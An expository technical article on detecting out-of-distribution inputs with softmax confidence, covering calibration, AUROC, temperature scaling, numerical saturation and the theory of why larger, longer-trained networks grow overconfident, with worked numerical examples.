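# Network size, overconfidence and the detection of unfamiliar inputs by softmax confidence

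## Softmax confidence, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a deployed machine-learning model receives an input from outside the distribution of its training data. For a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, this is usually an object whose class is not on the list. For example, a network trained only on animals will classify a photograph of an aeroplane as an animal. A system that can detect such an input can pass it to a person or fall back on another sensor.

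The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to use the probability that the classifier assigns to its own answer, which it computes anyway. Familiar inputs tend to get high probabilities and unfamiliar ones lower probabilities, so a low probability suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Many people believe that this signal becomes less reliable as networks grow, because large networks are overconfident on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This belief combines several claims that need to be tested separately.

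### From logits to a confidence score

Take a small network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. For each image it computes three raw scores, the logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. With K classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

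Suppose a photograph of a cat produces logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for horse. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Raising the cat logit to 5 increases its probability to about 0.95. Because the exponential grows so fast, modest differences between logits are enough to produce a sharp output, one with nearly all the probability on a single class.

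When the input is an aeroplane, the three probabilities must still sum to one, because softmax divides each exponential by their total and there is no fourth class. At least one animal therefore gets a third or more. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, so its output ranks the listed classes against each other but doesn't separately measure whether any of them fits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. An aeroplane with logits of −3, −5 and −7, low scores for every animal, would be classified as a cat with probability 0.867, the same as the real cat.

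Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, thought this closed design caused much of the problem with unknown objects. In their view, only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce a low probability for every class. Their replacement for softmax, OpenMax, drops the requirement that the known classes' probabilities sum to one and estimates a probability for "unknown" from the distance between an input's activations and those typical of each class.

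How often real networks behave like the one in the invented aeroplane example has to be measured, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a reason to expect it at least sometimes. A cat-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that shares a feature separating cats from dogs. They distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. Either kind of uncertainty can be high while the other is low. Classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, give uncertain outputs for pictures containing several objects, even though such pictures are familiar. They are about as confident on images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on familiar photographs.

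### The detector and how to score it

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the softmax probabilities and serves as both the network's confidence and a detection score. The detector accepts or rejects an input by comparing its MSP with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it accepts the cat, whose MSP is 0.867. It rejects an aeroplane with logits 1, 0.5 and −0.5, whose MSP is 0.547, but accepts the aeroplane with uniformly low logits.

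A higher threshold rejects more unfamiliar inputs, such as aeroplanes, but also more familiar ones, such as cats. A common convention is to set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. Li and colleagues found that this share was more than 60% across 14 ImageNet models, averaging over MSP and three related scores computed from the logits.

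To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct acceptances against the rate of false ones at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. Suppose three familiar images have MSPs of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.80 and 0.50. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.60 against 0.80), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Scoring inputs at random would give 50% on average. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size.

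### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made MSP the standard point of comparison in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They set two tasks across images, text and speech: distinguishing a classifier's correct predictions from its errors, and distinguishing familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The image classifiers were a small fully connected network for MNIST (handwritten digits) and a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes).

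On the first task, MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. Results on the second task varied much more, as the following selection shows.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
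| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Typeface characters (notMNIST) | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 75% | 65% |
| Newswire, part-of-speech tagging | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |
| English speech (TIMIT) | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

Their warning is based on the figures in the last column. A digit classifier gave pure random noise an average confidence of 91%. Confidence was also high for wrong answers on familiar data, with an average MSP of 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the softmax probability is "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation", but that it still works as a detector because familiar, correctly classified inputs tend to score even higher.

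In the table, the digit classifier assigned noise a mean confidence of 91% and the newswire tagger assigned weblog text 93%, yet the AUROC was 90% for the classifier and 61% for the tagger. The comparison is loose because the networks and tasks differ, but it shows that average confidence on unfamiliar inputs does not by itself determine how well a detector works. The confidence scores for familiar inputs matter just as much.

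The image figures are probably a little too favorable, because the familiar inputs seem to include only correctly classified test images. One passage of the paper describes them as the whole test set, but with the same noise as the unfamiliar inputs, the familiar share of the pool drops from 49% for CIFAR-10 to 43% for CIFAR-100, where the classifier makes more errors. Misclassified images tend to have low MSPs, so excluding them widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a detector in use can't exclude them.

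Later researchers have mostly confirmed that the method works better than its reputation suggests. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) reported an AUROC of 75% to 99% for detecting unfamiliar inputs across datasets and architectures, and noted that modifications meant to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. Li and colleagues (2025) still counted MSP among the highly competitive methods, although their paper was otherwise critical of the whole approach.

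### Calibration

Hendrycks and Gimpel's complaint about misleading probabilities concerns calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. In the illustration of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right. Formally, with predicted class $\hat{Y}$, true class $Y$ and confidence $\hat{P}$, perfect calibration means

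$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Nobody can check this exactly with finite data, because almost no two predictions share precisely the same confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets round the problem by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions. For n predictions in M bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

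$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here is an invented case with a ten-class classifier, 100 familiar test images and three bins.

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Above 2/3 | 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

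The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13. Average confidence over all 100 images is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.64, so the classifier is overconfident by 0.11. The ECE is larger because confidence is below accuracy in the lowest bin, and the ECE adds that gap where a plain average would subtract it. A high ECE alone therefore does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) lists binning as a known source of bias in the measure.

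ECE measures calibration on familiar data. When the animal classifier is shown an aeroplane, none of its possible answers is correct, so its accuracy is zero and any high confidence counts as overconfidence.

### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

The aeroplane belongs to a new class. A blurred photograph of a dog looks unlike the training images, but it still belongs to a class the network knows. Researchers call this covariate shift, and they disagree about how a detector should treat it. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that earlier studies either left such images out or treated them as out-of-distribution (OOD). They objected that flagging a recognisable dog works against the aim of generalising beyond the training data.

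Inputs can also be labelled familiar or unfamiliar by whether the classifier gets them right. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) contrasts this approach, called failure detection, with new-class detection, which counts every covariate-shifted image as familiar. If the classifier misreads a blurred photo of a dog and gives it a low confidence score, that score is a false alarm in new-class detection but a success in failure detection.

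The 2016 baseline paper tested its method both on inputs from new classes and on unusual inputs from known classes. For example, scene photographs shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier belong to new classes, but product reviews shown to a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews are still positive or negative, and English speech with traffic noise in the background also belongs to known classes. Unless stated otherwise, "unfamiliar" here means that the input's true class was absent from training.

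New classes also differ in how closely they resemble the old ones, and researchers call the closer ones near OOD and the more distant ones far OOD. In the *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the near group for CIFAR-10 consists of photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far group consists of digits, textures and scenery. With a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, MSP had an AUROC of 88.0% on the near group and 90.7% on the far group. For ImageNet, with a 50-layer ResNet, the figures were 76.0% and 85.2%.

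With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, however, near datasets were easier to detect than far ones, at 80.3% against 77.8%. Part of the wide ImageNet gap also comes from how the datasets were grouped. Zhang and colleagues found resemblance too hard to define across 1,000 classes, so they grouped those datasets by how difficult they were for detectors.

### The claim in three links

With these terms the belief about large networks becomes a chain:

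1. Size raises confidence relative to accuracy on familiar inputs.
2. Size raises confidence on unfamiliar inputs.
3. Detection by MSP therefore gets worse.

The claim about familiar inputs comes largely from Guo and colleagues, who reported that ECE rose with depth and width. Wang presents high capacity as the general underlying cause of miscalibration. The inference from overconfidence to poor detection is more often left untested. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025), which uses laser-scanner data, states that softmax outputs are overconfident, including on inputs far from the training data, and that this limits their power to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

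That inference may not hold, because confidence could rise on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs without changing the order of the scores, which would leave AUROC unchanged. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) offers early evidence that the inference can fail. It repeated the depth-and-width protocol of Guo and colleagues with detection as the outcome and found that detection largely tracked accuracy, with no sign that larger networks did worse.

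Different kinds of evidence bear on different links in the chain. Theory about training can explain why a network keeps raising its confidence on examples it already classifies correctly, but this applies only to familiar data. A separate body of theory deals with outputs far from the training data. Controlled experiments that vary depth or width and hold the rest of the training fixed can in principle test every link, but only where the experimenters measured the relevant quantity. An ECE curve for familiar data, for example, doesn't show how confident the network is on unfamiliar inputs.

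Comparisons of published models show whether larger networks detect unfamiliar inputs better or worse in practice. They are weak evidence about whether size causes the difference, because large models often also differ from small ones in training data and method. Rescaling or retraining the confidence of a network of fixed size tests how confidence affects detection, but not whether size raises confidence.

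## When sharper outputs harm a detector and when they do not

Higher confidence can harm a detector in two ways. It can raise the scores of unfamiliar inputs above a fixed threshold but still below those of familiar inputs, or it can raise them above the scores of familiar inputs. Resetting the threshold fixes only the first problem. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so only the second problem lowers it.

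### A threshold in the wrong place

With two classes, MSP equals $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin m is the gap between the higher and lower logits. Suppose a familiar input has a margin of 3 and an unfamiliar one a margin of 1. Their MSPs are 0.953 and 0.731, so a detector with a threshold of 0.9 accepts the familiar input and rejects the unfamiliar one.

Tripling every logit raises the margins to 9 and 3 and the MSPs to 0.9999 and 0.953, so the detector accepts both inputs. But the familiar input still scores higher, so AUROC is unchanged. The old threshold of 0.9 corresponded to a margin of 2.20. Tripling that margin gives 6.59, or an MSP of 0.9986, and a detector with this new threshold makes the same decisions as the original.

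This failure comes from the threshold, and how much it matters depends on how the detector is used. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between comparing methods, which calls for a measure covering all thresholds, and deploying a system, which requires one fixed threshold. An engineer who swaps in a sharper network and keeps the threshold at 0.9 may accept many more unfamiliar inputs even though the AUROC is the same. Absolute confidence also matters when a person acts on the number.

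Choosing a threshold does not require meaningful probabilities. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that an engineer can set it on held-out data to meet a practical requirement, such as rejecting only 20% of cases. The convention of passing 95% of familiar inputs works the same way, so the threshold adjusts when the logits are tripled.

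Such a threshold controls only what happens on data like the held-out set. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier so that at most 15% of the accepted predictions would be wrong. The limit held on familiar test images but began to fail as they corrupted the images more heavily. Their detector used a separately trained confidence score, but MSP has the same limitation. A threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs doesn't determine how many unfamiliar ones pass.

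### Temperature scaling

Multiplying all logits by one factor is a form of temperature scaling, which divides them by a positive number T, the temperature:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Tripling the logits is the same as setting the temperature T to 1/3. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the output and temperatures above 1 soften it. At very high temperatures all classes get nearly equal probabilities, and as T approaches zero the top class's probability approaches 1. Changing the temperature never changes how the classes rank for a given input, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

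The usual purpose is to correct overconfidence. After training, engineers leave the network as it is and choose the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on n held-out familiar examples, where $y_i$ is the true class of example i:

$$\text{NLL}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p^{(T)}_{y_i}(x_i).$$

Suppose a two-class network gives each of 100 held-out images a margin of 3, and therefore a confidence of 0.953, but classifies only 80 of them correctly. The NLL is lowest when the confidence is 0.80, which requires a margin of 1.39, so the fitted temperature is 3/1.39, or about 2.16.

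Guo and colleagues popularised the method for neural networks in 2017, but Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. They also describe how the fit goes wrong if the network classifies every held-out example correctly, because the NLL then keeps falling as T approaches zero. A held-out set too small to contain an error will therefore make the network more overconfident. Forbidding temperatures below 1 is a simple safeguard.

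### More than two classes

With two classes, one temperature for all inputs cannot change which of them scores higher, because it divides every margin by the same number. With three or more classes it can. Let $d_j$ be the distance by which the logit of class j falls short of the top logit. Then

$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-d_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a ten-class network receives two inputs. For input A, the second-highest logit is 2 below the highest, and the other eight are so low that they add almost nothing to the softmax denominator. For input B, the other nine logits are all 3 below the highest.

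| Factor applied to all logits | MSP of A | MSP of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.332 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.978 |
| 2.2 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.9989 |

The order flips at a factor of about 2.2. At low temperatures the closest rival contributes most of the sum, so the ranking depends mainly on the gap to that rival, which is 2 for A and 3 for B. At high temperatures all the rivals contribute similar amounts, so the ranking depends mainly on the average gap, which is much larger for A.

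Tripling the logits harms the detector if A is familiar and B unfamiliar, because the original logits rank them correctly. If A is the unfamiliar one, tripling corrects a mistake. Either could happen in practice, since a familiar photograph that might show a wolf or a husky has one close rival class, but so might a photograph of an unknown animal that resembles two known ones. Measurements on real data are therefore needed to tell whether tripling helps or harms.

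Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give a similar three-class example but expect such swaps to be very rare. They argue that two inputs have equal MSPs only at isolated temperatures, and only if their logits are finely tuned. This seems to understate the effect, because a pair stays swapped after its scores cross. A and B tie at a factor of 2.2 and are in reversed order at every larger factor. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many pairs cross anywhere between the old temperature and the new one.

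Small changes in temperature may well preserve most of the ranking of inputs by confidence, but large changes may not. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), a temperature of about 15 lowered the AUROC for separating correct and incorrect predictions from 0.841 to 0.789. Even moderate temperatures can reorder inputs. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which the ranking of three images is different at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3. For this reason, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports detection results with and without scaling.

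Applying a strictly increasing function to the MSP itself preserves the order of the scores for any number of classes. Some calibration methods use a step function instead. Histogram binning, for example, replaces every confidence in a bin with the same value, which creates ties. These ties lowered AUROC in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024).

### Saturation

Very sharp outputs also create ties through rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. For two classes, $e^{-m}$ is that small when the margin $m$ exceeds about 17, so the computed MSP is exactly 1. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) proves that raising the top logit further does not change the top probability once it has rounded to 1. Two inputs with margins of 6 and 7 have different MSPs, but tripling all logits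 raises their margins to 18 and 21, and both MSPs round to 1.

Rounding can lower AUROC substantially. If 80% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones have scores that round to 1, then 32% of all familiar-unfamiliar pairs are tied. Ties count half, so these pairs contribute 16 points to the AUROC. The same pairs would contribute about 29 points if the exact scores ranked 90% of them correctly.

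Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when the ranking got much worse after they stored logits in 16-bit form to save disk space. They then compared three levels of precision for a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The AUROC here measures how well MSP separates correct from incorrect predictions on familiar CIFAR-10 images.

| Precision | Convolutional network: rounded to 1 | AUROC | Vision transformer: rounded to 1 | AUROC |
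|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 41.5% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 69.3% |
| 32-bit | 1.5% | 93.7% | 81.8% | 85.9% |
| 64-bit | 0.0% | 93.7% | 1.9% | 94.9% |

In the default 32-bit setting, rounding worsened the transformer's result by 9 points and barely affected the convolutional network's. The transformer was more accurate and more confident. This shows that a comparison between a very confident network and a less confident one can partly measure rounding. It doesn't test the effect of size, because the networks also differed in design and the transformer had been pretrained on ImageNet. Jaeger and colleagues warn that the rounding problem also affects published comparisons of OOD detectors that use MSP with vision transformers.

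They recommend either computing softmax in 64-bit precision or dividing the logits by a temperature first. Higher precision is better for keeping the original ranking, since a temperature can change the order when there are more than two classes. Another option is to leave the leading 1 out of the denominator of the MSP formula and rank inputs by the remaining sum. A smaller sum means a higher MSP, and a computer can store very small sums without rounding them to zero.

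### When no rescaling helps

So far every change has multiplied all logits by the same factor. A larger network is a different function, and its margins may grow by different amounts on different inputs. Suppose a large two-class network has a margin of 5 on a familiar input, up from 3 in a small network, and a margin of 6 on an unfamiliar input, up from 1. The familiar input's MSP rises from 0.953 to 0.993, and the unfamiliar input's rises from 0.731 to 0.998. No threshold can now accept the familiar input and reject the unfamiliar one. Dividing both margins by any temperature doesn't help, because the unfamiliar input's margin remains larger.

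The next table applies several kinds of growth to three familiar and three unfamiliar inputs, again with two classes.

| Change | Familiar margins | Unfamiliar margins | Mean MSP on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 1, 2.5 | 0.76 | 89% |
| All margins × 3 | 6, 9, 12 | 1.5, 3, 7.5 | 0.92 | 89% |
| Familiar × 2, unfamiliar × 5 | 4, 6, 8 | 2.5, 5, 12.5 | 0.97 | 56% |
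| Familiar × 5, unfamiliar × 2 | 10, 15, 20 | 1, 2, 5 | 0.87 | 100% |

Confidence on unfamiliar inputs rises in all three altered networks, but detection stays the same in one, gets much worse in another and becomes perfect in the third. The outcome depends on how much the margins on familiar inputs also grow, so a study of network size has to measure both changes.

Once unfamiliar inputs have larger margins than familiar ones, fixing the detector requires information that a single shared temperature doesn't add. Rabanser and Papernot make the same point about separating correct from incorrect predictions, where they favour methods that reorder inputs, such as averaging several independently trained networks. Mattei and Loureiro mention another option, using a second network to choose a temperature for each input. This can reorder inputs even with two classes, but whether the new order is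 better depends on what the second network has learned about unfamiliar inputs.

### What calibration on familiar data leaves open

Temperature scaling often calibrates a network well on familiar data, as intended. Guo and colleagues explicitly state the condition that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, but unfamiliar inputs violate it.

Consider a network that is perfectly calibrated on familiar inputs, so that it is right on 90% of those it scores at 90%. In use, a tenth of the inputs with that score belong to unknown classes. The network is wrong on all of these, so its accuracy at a stated confidence of 90% is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In general, if a share u of the inputs at confidence p are of unknown classes, accuracy among them is

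$$(1-u)\,p.$$

Calibration on familiar data does not limit u. Two networks could each score 300 familiar inputs at 90% and classify 270 of them correctly, while one also gives that score to 10 unfamiliar inputs and the other to 60. Across all inputs with this score, the first network would be right on 270 of 310 (87%) and the second on 270 of 360 (75%). A calibration test on familiar data would find no difference between them.

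A classifier can be well calibrated without ranking inputs usefully. If it is right on 80% of familiar inputs and assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every input, familiar or not, its ECE on familiar data is zero but its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is 50%. A poorly calibrated classifier can still have an AUROC of 100%, for example by giving every familiar input 0.52 and every unfamiliar one 0.51, however far those numbers are from its accuracy.

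Adding unfamiliar inputs to the held-out set does not easily solve this problem. Computing the NLL requires the probability of the true class, but the true class of an input from an unknown class is not on the network's list. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative, which is to fit the temperature by matching average confidence to accuracy. This method could count unfamiliar inputs as errors, but the resulting temperature would be right only for the held-out set's particular mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the share of unfamiliar inputs later doubled, the network would be overconfident again.

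## Theory: why training raises confidence when a network has capacity to spare

The first step in the argument is that size raises confidence relative to accuracy on familiar inputs. The usual explanation starts from cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers minimise during training, which is the NLL on the training examples. A network can lower this loss by classifying more examples correctly or by becoming more confident about those it already gets right. As Wang describes the standard account, once training has removed the classification errors, further training pushes the probabilities towards 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. A large network is more likely to reach that stage.

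### Scale and direction

To see why confidence keeps rising, write each logit as $z_k = s\,u_k$, where the scale s is a positive number shared by all examples and the $u_k$ fix the proportions between the logits. For an example whose true class is y, the loss is

$$\ell(s) = -\log p_y = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-s(u_y - u_j)}\Bigr),$$

and its derivative with respect to the scale is

$$\frac{d\ell}{ds} = -\sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(u_y - u_j).$$

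If the network classifies the example correctly, $u_y$ exceeds every other $u_j$, so every term in the sum is positive. The loss therefore falls as the scale grows, however large the scale already is. The cat photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 0 has a loss of 0.143, and doubling the logits cuts it to 0.018. If the photograph actually showed a dog, the same doubling would raise the loss from 2.14 to 4.02.

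Misclassified training examples therefore limit the scale. As in the temperature-scaling example, a two-class network that gives every training example the same margin has its lowest loss when its confidence equals its accuracy.

| Errors per 100 training examples | Margin with the lowest loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 0.99 |
| 0 | none (the loss keeps falling) | approaches 1 |

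The last row shows the same failure that occurs in temperature scaling when the held-out set contains no errors. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that, for any number of classes and any margins, if a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the loss.

### How fast the logits grow

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this situation for a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the input features. They assumed that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly, and that nothing in the training penalises large weights. After t steps, the weights are

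$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that separates the classes with the widest gap and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of the weights settles, but their size grows without limit.

The margin grows slowly because the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. At a large margin $m$, the gradient is roughly proportional to $e^{-m}$, so the number of steps needed for each further unit of margin grows exponentially. Training for ten times as many steps adds only about 2.3 to the smallest margin, while the training loss falls to about a tenth.

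The theorem covers linear classifiers with two or more classes, and deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer. Soudry and colleagues also trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, and it behaved much as the theory predicts.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
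| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.9% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the network made fewer mistakes, because the loss on the remaining mistakes became much larger. If the misclassified 8.9% account for nearly all of the final loss, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the true class. In the linear theory, a single validation example on the wrong side of the final boundary is enough to make the validation loss grow without limit, in proportion to log t.

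Logits can grow even more easily in deep networks than in linear ones. In a network of L layers with ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every logit by $c^L$. Increasing all the weights of a three-layer network by 10% scales its logits up by 33%. In most other designs, scaling up the last layer's weights also scales up the logits.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found evidence that training does move in this direction. They were studying grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic without weight decay and compared each update with the direction that only rescales the logits. After training accuracy reached 100%, the cosine similarity between the two rose to as much as 0.9 in the output layers,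 where 1 means identical directions. The logits stopped growing only when rounding made the softmax probability of the correct class exactly 1 and its gradient zero.

Such an update multiplies the logits of every input, familiar or not, by the same factor. This has the same effect as lowering the softmax temperature, which can make a network badly overconfident without making it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Real training also changes the direction of the weights, which the theorem about scale does not cover.

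### When test accuracy lags behind

Growing logits cause overconfidence only if the network is less accurate on new data than on its training data. Suppose a two-class network classifies all its training examples correctly but only 73% of its test examples, and gives every input the same margin. The table shows this network as the margin grows. The last column gives the training time needed to reach each margin, relative to the first row, if gradient descent with very small steps changes only the margin.

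| Confidence | Margin | Training NLL | Test NLL | Test error | Test ECE | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 27% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 27% | 0.17 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 1.25 | 27% | 0.26 | 38 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 1.87 | 27% | 0.27 | 372 |

At a confidence of 0.73 the network is calibrated on the test data, and its test NLL of 0.58 is the lowest it can reach without changing any predictions. Raising confidence to 0.99 lowers the loss on each correct answer by 0.30 but raises the loss on each wrong one from 1.31 to 4.61. The test NLL therefore rises to 1.25, although the error rate stays at 27%. Guo and colleagues observed a similar divergence between test NLL and test error in their training curves.

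The training data give no warning of this. Training accuracy is 100%, so the network is slightly underconfident on its training set, and the ECE there falls from 0.27 in the first row to 0.001 in the last. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) proves a general version. If a network with K classes fits every training example and Q is the average of $e^{-m}$ over the training examples, where m is the margin of the true class, then

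$$\frac{Q}{K} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} \le (K-1)\,Q.$$

Larger margins thus drive the calibration error on the training set towards zero while they may be increasing it on the test set.

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) also derives that confidence rises with every margin, but cautions that this doesn't by itself imply worse calibration, which also depends on whether accuracy rises as much. If the network in the example reached 99% test accuracy, a confidence of 0.99 would match its accuracy. Larger networks are often more accurate as well as more confident, and the theory cannot determine which rises faster.

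### What extra capacity adds

Capacity matters mainly because it makes a perfect fit possible. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, for a linear classifier with randomly labelled examples, the interpolation threshold is one weight for every two examples. A classifier with fewer weights almost certainly makes some training errors, which keep the best scale finite. With more weights, it can fit even random labels, and the scale has no finite optimum.

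Real labels follow a pattern but also contain some noise. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed this case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. In their model, the features follow a normal distribution and determine only the probability of each label, so no classifier could be right every time. When there are at least as many feature dimensions as training examples, the training set is still separable. Gradient descent then fits the noise, and if it runs to convergence, the test NLL goes to infinity. The average squared gap between predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant, however long training runs.

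More capacity can also make this stage happen earlier. In the simplest linear case, where all examples lie at the same distance γ from the boundary, the margin after t steps is roughly $\log(\gamma^2 t)$, so doubling the distance produces the same confidence in a quarter of the steps. Adding features to a linear classifier often increases the largest achievable γ and can never reduce it, because the classifier can give the new features zero weight.

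Prieto and colleagues saw a related effect when they changed how easily a network could memorise its training set. With less training data, more examples reached a probability that rounded to 1 earlier in training. When they replaced the long vectors encoding each number with random binary vectors of 14 entries, the data became harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together. Neither experiment varied the depth or width of the network.

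### What limits the growth

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Growth stops where a further increase in the weights would add as much to the penalty as it removes from the cross-entropy. In the worked example, if the network has a single weight equal to the margin m and the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}m^2$, the balance is

$$\lambda\,m = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

With a weight decay of λ = 0.27, the network's confidence stops rising at about 0.73, and with λ = 0.0022 it stops at 0.99. A fixed amount of weight decay therefore keeps confidence below 1, but calibration requires the right amount. This also makes it harder to compare networks of different sizes, because the same setting may limit confidence to different degrees in a small network and a large one.

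Early stopping works similarly. Wu and colleagues proved that gradient descent stopped at the right time gives calibrated probabilities as the training set grows, even with more parameters than examples. In their model, spare capacity therefore causes overconfidence only if training continues too long. They matched each stopping time to a strength of weight penalty and found that the two solutions differ by at most 45 degrees in direction and a factor of about 3.4 in size. However, their ideal stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice.

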